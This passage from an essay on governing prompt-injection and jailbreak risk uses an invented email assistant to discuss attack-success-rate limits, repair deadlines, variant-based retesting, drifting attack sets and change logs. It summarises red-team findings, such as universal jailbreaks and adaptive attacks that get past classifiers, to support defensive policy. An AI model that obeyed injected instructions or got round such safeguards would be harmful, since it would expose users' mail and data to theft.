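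Swanda and colleagues recommend writing a text pattern as a stopgap while the classifier is being retrained. Patterns suit attacks that reuse a template, and staff can easily check one in advance by running it on a large store of old prompts to see exactly what it would have blocked. Retraining can change the classifier's behaviour in unexpected places, so Cisco first runs the new version in "shadow mode", where it scores live traffic without blocking anything. The whole release takes days to weeks. Swanda and colleagues don't report how much this process lowers the ASR.

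The email assistant's operator could finish a basic shadow test in a day. Only about 100 of the 10 million daily documents are malicious, so almost every document the new classifier would block is harmless. The operator can therefore get a good estimate of the false-positive rate by counting those documents. A longer test would help find problems that affect only a few customers.

### Blocking more or permitting less

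Suppose that after the repair the assistant's ASR returns to its usual 0.4%, or 12 thefts a month. The classifier's false-positive rate also happens to be 0.4%, so it blocks 40,000 harmless documents a day. A lower cut-off would halve the ASR but raise the false-positive rate to 1%, or 100,000 documents a day. The company would prevent six thefts a month by blocking 60,000 more harmless documents a day, or 300,000 for each theft prevented. If a customer loses one minute to each blocked document, the extra blocks take up 1,000 hours a day.

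The operator could instead keep the same cut-off and require approval for mail to new addresses. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 such messages a day, each approval takes ten seconds, and nine in ten thefts would involve mail to a new address.

| Change | Thefts per month | Customers' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | none |
| Lower cut-off | 6 | 1,000 hours |
| Approval, if users refuse every theft | 1.2 | 28 hours |
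| Approval, if users refuse half | 6.6 | 28 hours |

Even if users are careless, requiring their approval prevents almost as many thefts as the lower cut-off and takes about 1/36 as much time. The two would take the same amount of time only if the assistant sent 360,000 messages a day to new addresses.

Limiting permissions inconveniences honest users less when the attack requires an action they seldom need. It doesn't work when the answer itself does the harm. For example, a chatbot needs no extra permissions to explain how to build a weapon, so the developer has to lower the attack success rate, make the chatbot refuse the whole topic or restrict who may ask.

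Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update reduced the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, although the classifier still blocks subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no attack success rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the update also helped attackers.

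### Setting deadlines by severity

Software security offers a model for deadlines. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates and combines two earlier directives. It tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the answer for every combination:

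| Attackers known to use the flaw | Attackers can automate it | Control gained | Deadline if strangers can reach the system | Deadline if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
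| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | next major upgrade |

Agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, requires compliance with its own matching rules by 7 December 2026. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's acting director encouraged other organisations to adopt similar policies.

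For six of the eight combinations in the table, cutting strangers off from the system lengthens the deadline. An AI operator can use the same principle. While automatic sending is off, a successful injection can do much less damage, so the engineers can have two weeks for a repair that would otherwise be due within days. The invented company could adapt the model like this, with placeholder numbers:

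| Finding | Switch off automatic sending within | Repair the safeguard, or stop reading outside mail, within |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows that thieves have used the technique | 1 hour | 3 days, plus a search for every affected mailbox |
| One document works on most mailboxes, with no sign of use | 4 hours | 14 days |
| The weekly test exceeds 1%, with no sign of use | 4 hours | 14 days |
| The attack works only with a rare setting, with no sign of use | 24 hours, for customers with that setting | 60 days |

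The last column gives the consequence if the engineers miss the deadline. SecurityWeek reports that one of CISA's earlier directives required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late.

The operator of an AI system may have to invent a repair, whereas an agency patching software can often install an update that the software's maker has already written. There may be no faulty line of code to replace, because the model takes in the user's request and the attacker's text in the same way. A classifier in front of the model can also fail. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a jailbreak that got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier in at least 92% of attempts on three models.

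The rule should require the operator to bring the risk back within the limit by a deadline, through a repair, a lasting restriction or both. It should not require the operator to remove the flaw completely by then, because nobody could reliably do so.

### Testing before closing

The easiest way to pass a retest is to block the exact attack that was reported, but this can leave the underlying flaw in place. In *P2Patch* (2026), a study of software repair, 41% of the repair system's runs produced a patch that stopped the original exploit but later failed against another exploit of the same flaw. A retest using only the original exploit would have passed all of these patches. Further repairs often failed too, although the number of cases was small. Similarly, an AI system that blocks a reported jailbreak can still be vulnerable to a reworded version.

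The closing test for the email assistant should therefore include new variants of the attack. The operator would reopen automatic sending only if the repaired system passes all four parts:

- None of the 16 original documents succeeds.
- None of 300 new documents succeeds. They use the technique behind the 12 related cases, but with different wording, languages, file types and positions in the text.
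- Two weekly tests in a row give an ASR of 0.5% or less, as the existing rule requires.
- The false-positive rate stays within its limit, both on ordinary mail and on harmless documents that resemble the attack, such as a colleague's genuine request to forward a report.

If all 300 variants fail, the 95% upper bound on the technique's ASR is about 1%. This bound holds only if the variants really differ, so a reviewer should check that they do. *P2Patch* asked for distinct exploits but did not automatically check that each took a different route.

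The variants should come from people who haven't seen the repair's training data. If the language model that wrote the training imitations also writes the test, the classifier will probably do better than it would against a real attacker. When a variant succeeds, the engineers will want to train on it, so the next repair must be tested on 300 new ones. Later attackers will adapt to the repaired classifier, so the variants that passed go into the weekly attack set.

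Some repairs will never pass, in which case the head of security can close the breach by making the restriction permanent, for example by always requiring approval for mail to new addresses. The flaw should still be recorded as unfixed, so that nobody later removes the approval step thinking the engineers fixed it.

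## Keeping the threshold valid as attacks change

After a breach, the hypothetical email assistant has a repaired classifier and a weekly test that includes the attack it now blocks. That test becomes less informative over time because attackers invent new techniques, engineers train on the attacks they know, and the product changes. In a year, the assistant could be much safer or much more dangerous with the same 0.4% attack success rate. The operator has to find out why the rate changed or stayed the same.

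### Four changes that affect the rate or its meaning

| Change | ASR on the old attack set | ASR on new attacks | Real risk from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks appear | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Engineers fit the defence to the old test | Falls | Changes little | Falls slightly or not at all |
| The operator or developer updates the system | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls, sometimes while the ASR stays the same |
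| Attackers' other tools improve | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the tools help find attacks | Rises if the tools make a success more useful, falls if they make it unnecessary |

#### New attacks on an unchanged system

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by its parent agency, NIST, measured how much new attacks can raise the ASR. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent carries out ordinary tasks in four simulated environments, such as an office workspace and a bank. Some of the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

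The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then used a random subset of the workspace tasks to write attacks specifically for the model being tested. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the product.

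Both figures are for the best attack in each group, so an average over all the attacks might have risen less. The experiment also covered only one model, and newer models resist injection much better. But CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people later made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and broke each model at least once. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that got past 12 defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

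OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result can depend on the attacker. FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for it, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had described several almost three weeks earlier. UK AISI tested the model in repeated rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, and often needed only hours to develop one. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. The jailbreak that AI Frontiers mentioned in August is probably one of these.

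Unlike ordinary attackers, UK AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards than UK AISI did. Even so, UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

#### Defences fitted to the test

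An attack's success rate can fall quickly when engineers know the attack. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The best one let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After further repairs, the rate was 0%. That result applies only to this attack, and UK AISI's testers found others.

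The same system card gives results for two sets of prompt injections. One contains known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. The other contains stronger attacks, in a similar format, on web search and function calling (the model's use of other software). The table converts OpenAI's scores into ASRs.

| Model | Known attacks on connectors | Stronger attacks on search and function calling |
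|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the ASR for known attacks fell by more than 90%, while the ASR for stronger attacks fell by less than a third. An operator with a 5% limit on known attacks would have approved GPT-5.2, even though more than 40% of the stronger attacks succeeded. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the models on the known attacks, and the two sets of attacks have different targets, so fitting to the known attacks is only one possible explanation for the gap. Whatever the cause, the test on known attacks can no longer show improvement.

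Fitting a defence to known attacks still reduces the real risk, because many attackers copy attacks they find online. But the risk falls by less than the measured attack success rate does.

#### Updates to the system

An update can make one kind of attack harder and another easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on cybersecurity prompts from real traffic, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5, but it safely handled 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8%. OpenAI calls the biology result a slight regression. A threshold applied to the average of the two scores could miss it.

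A product's name may not identify the system either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to the system card, ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. A business that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a test report therefore has to check which version the testers used. The supplement's prompt-injection section gives results only for the known connector attacks, on which the August version scored 100%, so readers can't tell whether that version resists the stronger attacks as well as the July version did.

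Even a dedicated safeguard test can miss the version that people will use. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

Other updates, such as giving the email assistant access to a customer's cloud storage, can raise the harm from each successful attack without changing the ASR.

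#### Attackers' other tools

Better tools elsewhere can make a jailbreak pointless, as in the Log4Shell example, but they can also make a successful attack more valuable. A thief who once needed weeks to read a stolen mailbox can now have a language model pick out the passwords and bank details in minutes. Each theft then does the customer more harm, even though the assistant's ASR hasn't changed.

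Tools also affect the number of attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* predicted that attackers would increasingly use AI to work at unprecedented speed and scale. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it was announcing a product for defenders. If the prediction is right and attacks on the assistant rise tenfold, its success-rate limit for one theft a month must also fall tenfold. Testing the assistant would not reveal the need for this change.

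### A 5% limit and a harder test

Suppose a system with an ASR limit of 5% scores 2% on last year's attack set and, unchanged, 9% on a new one. The system now breaches the limit. If the operator multiplies the limit by 4.5, the ratio of the two results, the limit rises to 22.5% and the system passes by the same relative margin as before.

#### Keeping 5%

An operator that derived its 5% threshold from the harm it can tolerate has a strong reason to keep it. With 100 attacks a day, 5% means five successes a day. A customer whose mail is stolen loses just as much whether or not the technique was in last year's test. The operator has learned that the system was already more vulnerable than the old test showed.

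The best objection is that 9% is the rate for the testers' attacks, and real attackers may not have learned the new techniques yet. If a share s of real attacks resembles the new set and the rest resembles the old one, then:

real ASR = 2% + 7% × s

The real rate passes 5% only when s exceeds about 43%. When the new set is ready, the true share s might be 5%, which gives a real rate of 2.35%. But attackers tend to switch to whatever works, and s could rise within days after someone publishes a technique. The breach is best treated as a warning that the real rate will probably pass 5% soon. It justifies an easily reversed restriction more readily than a withdrawal.

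Keeping the same limit when the attack set is updated also gives testers a lot of influence over the result. If they fill the new set with attacks that beat this system last month, the attack success rate will be close to 100% however good the safeguards are. The rule should therefore require testers to choose attacks before they know whether those attacks work on the system. A company may also decide to fund a smaller red team if every discovery triggers a restriction, so the product team shouldn't control the red team's budget.

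#### Scaling to 22.5%

Scaling the limit follows the same logic as lowering the pass mark when an exam turns out to be harder than last year's, which examiners sometimes do so that students of equal ability get the same result. Scaling is reasonable if the purpose is to rank systems, or if 5% was only a typical result on the old attacks, like Android's 7% for fingerprint sensors.

The scaled limit of 22.5% fails as a limit on harm. At 100 attacks a day, it allows 22 or 23 successes, which are no less harmful because the test was harder. The calculation is also imprecise. If each set contained 1,000 independent attacks, chance alone could put the scaled limit anywhere from about 14% to 36%. The factor of 4.5 depends on the system as well as the attacks, so no single conversion preserves the old strictness for every system. A different system might score 4% on the old set and 6% on the new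 one, which would give a limit of 7.5%.

Repeated scaling can make the limit meaningless. Scaling it by the same factor again would raise it from 22.5% to 101%, and no system could breach it because an attack success rate can't exceed 100%.

The operator should keep the 5% threshold if it is meant to limit harm. If nobody can meet it against current attacks, the operator can change the product so that a successful attack does less damage, or its leadership can openly accept more harm. A 22.5% limit might be defensible on those terms, but someone with authority has to approve it as an increase in accepted harm, not as a technical correction.

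An alarm for sudden faults, by contrast, only has to sit above the system's normal rate. Suppose a new attack set raises the hypothetical email assistant's normal rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. The earlier formula, three standard deviations above the average, would now put the alarm at 1.8%. The operator can adopt that alarm but should still turn off automatic sending when the measured rate exceeds 1%. At a true rate of 0.9%, that would happen in about three weeks out of ten, which would be a nuisance but also a fair sign that the assistant is barely safe enough to send mail by itself.

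### Keeping two attack sets

An operator can run a fixed set of attacks to track the trend and a refreshed set to check whether the ASR has crossed the threshold. Comparing the two also helps diagnose problems. If the ASR on the fixed set falls from 2% to 0.1% while the ASR on new attacks stays near 9%, engineers have probably fitted the defence to the old attacks. If both rates rise after an update, the update is the likely cause.

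The email assistant's rule combines the two by replacing a quarter of its 1,000 documents each month. This can hide the effect of new attacks for a while. In the example with the 5% limit, the ASR would be 3.75% in the first month, when a quarter of the set is new, and would exceed the limit only in the second month, at 5.5%. An operator could also pass on purpose by mixing 1,500 old attacks with 1,000 new ones, which lowers the rate to 4.8% without any change to the system or the limit. The operator should therefore report results for new attacks separately and base the decision on them.

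The measured success rate also depends on which model the new attacks were developed against. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models worked less often on robust ones. A refreshed set built by attacking a cheap, weak model would therefore understate a strong model's vulnerability. Testing in an unrealistic environment can also understate vulnerability. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) ran 143,745 queries across eight settings, including 37 real applications, and found the real applications more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually test. The assistant's operator should run new attacks on a copy of the product.

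Test attacks lose their value if developers train on them. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes how the company limits disclosure for a benchmark it plans to update every quarter. The company released 95 attacks that worked on an openly available model but not on any closed model, gave developers the attacks on their own models, and held back a portion for future tests. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private portion.

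Even a fixed set needs maintenance. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added three kinds of attack goal: running a malicious program, stealing data in bulk and sending phishing emails. Such changes alone can move the average success rate. In one group of five goals, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom demand, the average was 57%, but the individual rates differed widely. An operator that adds or removes goals should therefore compare rates goal by goal.

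### Testing the previous version again

To separate the effect of an update from the effect of new attacks, the operator can run both versions of the system on both sets. Here is an invented result:

| | Old attack set | New attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 2% | 9% |
| Updated version | 1% | 12% |

The extra test shows that the new attacks account for seven of the ten points between last year's 2% and this year's 12%, and the update for three. Without that test, someone might blame the update for the whole increase. Results from the old set alone would have suggested that the update halved the risk.

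This design can mislead if testers wrote the new attacks against only one version. Attacks tailored to the updated version tend to make it look worse than the previous one, even if the previous one has just as many undiscovered weaknesses. Testers should spend equal time developing attacks against each version and run every attack on both.

The previous version may also be unavailable. A company that rents its model can lose access when the developer retires it, and the other safeguards may have changed too. OpenAI includes earlier models in its tables but notes that their results come from the latest versions, which can differ from those it tested at launch. An operator that wants a stable comparison must save the model version, classifiers, settings and instructions together, and a deployer may need a contract that allows this.

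### Limits stated as attacker effort

A limit in hours or dollars needs less revision as attacks change, because testers can use any technique known at the time of the test. In the email assistant's quarterly test, two specialists each have 40 hours to find a reusable document. If someone publishes a better method in March, the testers can use it in April under the same limit.

OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge over successive releases, so they may break a new model in fewer hours even if its safeguards are no weaker. Real attackers learn too, so a falling time partly reflects a real increase in risk. Davies also describes attacks growing more sophisticated as defences improve. To separate the effect of testers' experience from that of weaker safeguards, the operator could include one experienced team and one new team in each test.

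Dollar limits have a similar problem. If computing becomes half as expensive, safeguards that cost $14,000 to break will cost $7,000, even though the safeguards haven't changed. The operator should keep the limit in dollars, since real attackers also pay the lower price, but recalculate the cost of breaking the safeguards at current prices.

An effort limit can also become outdated if its toolkit stays the same. FAR.AI held back some attacks from its test, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* promises to raise the standard as attacks and defences evolve, but doesn't say how often or by how much. A buyer who writes the standard into a contract would need to specify whether the supplier must meet the version in force at signing or each later version.

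### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a permission makes the operator prove again that the system is safe enough. The email assistant's permission to send mail to any address could lapse 90 days after the assistant last passed a test on new attacks. If it had not passed another test by then, it could send mail only to addresses the user had written to before.

The old limit should stay in force until someone approves its replacement, because if it expires first, any delay leaves the system with no limit. Delay leaves the system more restricted if the permission expires instead. xAI dropped its 1-in-20 limit in a revised framework without giving a reason, and an expiry clause on the limit would have made that even easier.

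New attacks don't appear on a fixed schedule, though. A 90-day period is far too long if a serious attack appears on the second day, and it wastes testing time if nothing changes for a year. Fixed dates also tempt people to rush a test or extend the deadline, as Anthropic did after missing its three-month interval. An extension should be short, granted only once and recorded with the approver's name.

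### Triggers outside the test

Some events should lead to a new test immediately. The numbers for the invented assistant are placeholders.

| Event | Response | How the trigger can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes an attack on a similar product | Test 100 variants within 24 hours | Many attackers keep their methods private |
| The classifier blocks more than 50 near-identical documents in a day | Write variants and add them to the attack set | The classifier may miss the attack altogether |
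| The developer updates the model, or the assistant gains a permission | Run the full test before release | The developer may not announce a small update |
| A researcher or customer reports a theft | Try to reproduce it the same day | They may not know where to report it |

Near-identical documents are a better signal than the total number of blocked documents. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly blocks about 40,000 harmless documents a day. If attacks doubled from 100 to 200, the total would rise by at most 100, while chance alone moves it by about 200 on a typical day. A drop in blocked attacks is also ambiguous, because attackers may have given up or found a way past the classifier.

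Many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, according to AI Frontiers, so an operator that checks only the reports it receives will miss some outside findings. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for coordination. The project is at an early stage and can help only if developers respond.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. Anyone could post a false claim or send the assistant thousands of obvious attacks to force the company into a costly test. A short reproduction test can filter out most of these false alarms. If staff reproduce the attack, the restriction should begin without waiting for the next weekly result.

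### Revising the rule and recording the change

Each of these designs lets the operator loosen the limit while appearing to modernise the test. The operator could discard difficult attacks as "outdated", switch to a judge that misses more successful attacks, or allow fewer attempts. In CAISI's group of five attack goals, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so cutting the number of attempts could produce a large apparent improvement. A loosened test can be harder to spot than a higher limit because the published limit stays the same.

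The email assistant's operator could adopt these rules:

- Nobody changes the test and the limit in the same decision. At least one full test on the new attacks comes between them.
- The head of security may tighten the limit alone. Only the board may loosen it, and its reasons must refer to harm, not to the difficulty of passing.
- Nobody loosens the test or the limit while a breach is open.
- Testers run the old and new procedures side by side before switching, and record whether each would have found a breach.
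- Retired attacks go into an archive, and testers rerun a random sample of them twice a year in case an update has revived an old weakness.

Under the rule against changes during an open breach, the company would have to leave automatic sending off even if testers discovered that the breach came from the judge counting harmless drafts as thefts. An independent reviewer could approve a correction in that case, provided that the log shows the results before and after it.

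Each change needs a log entry that lets a stranger reconstruct the decision. An entry for the invented assistant might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 1 March 2027; saved version 14 of the assistant, with the model, classifier and settings listed |
| Change | 250 of the 1,000 documents replaced; same judge, one attempt per document |
| Reason | Researchers published a new technique in February |
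| Previous procedure | 4 successes in 1,000 (0.4%), no breach |
| New procedure | 3 successes in 750 retained documents (0.4%) and 6 in 250 new ones (2.4%); 9 in 1,000 overall (0.9%), no breach |
| Limit | 1% before and after |
| Follow-up | Test 1,000 more documents with the new technique within 24 hours, with automatic sending off until the result |
| Approval | Proposed by the test team, approved by the head of security |

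The overall attack success rate of 0.9% is just under the 1% limit, but the rate for the new documents alone is well over it. With only 250 new documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 5.2%, so the larger test is needed to tell whether the new technique's success rate exceeds 1%. If the log contained only the overall rate, readers wouldn't know that the new technique might exceed the limit.

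The company can publish most of a log like this without helping attackers, as long as it leaves out the attacks. Gray Swan similarly keeps its tracker's test items private while publishing dated results and a changelog.
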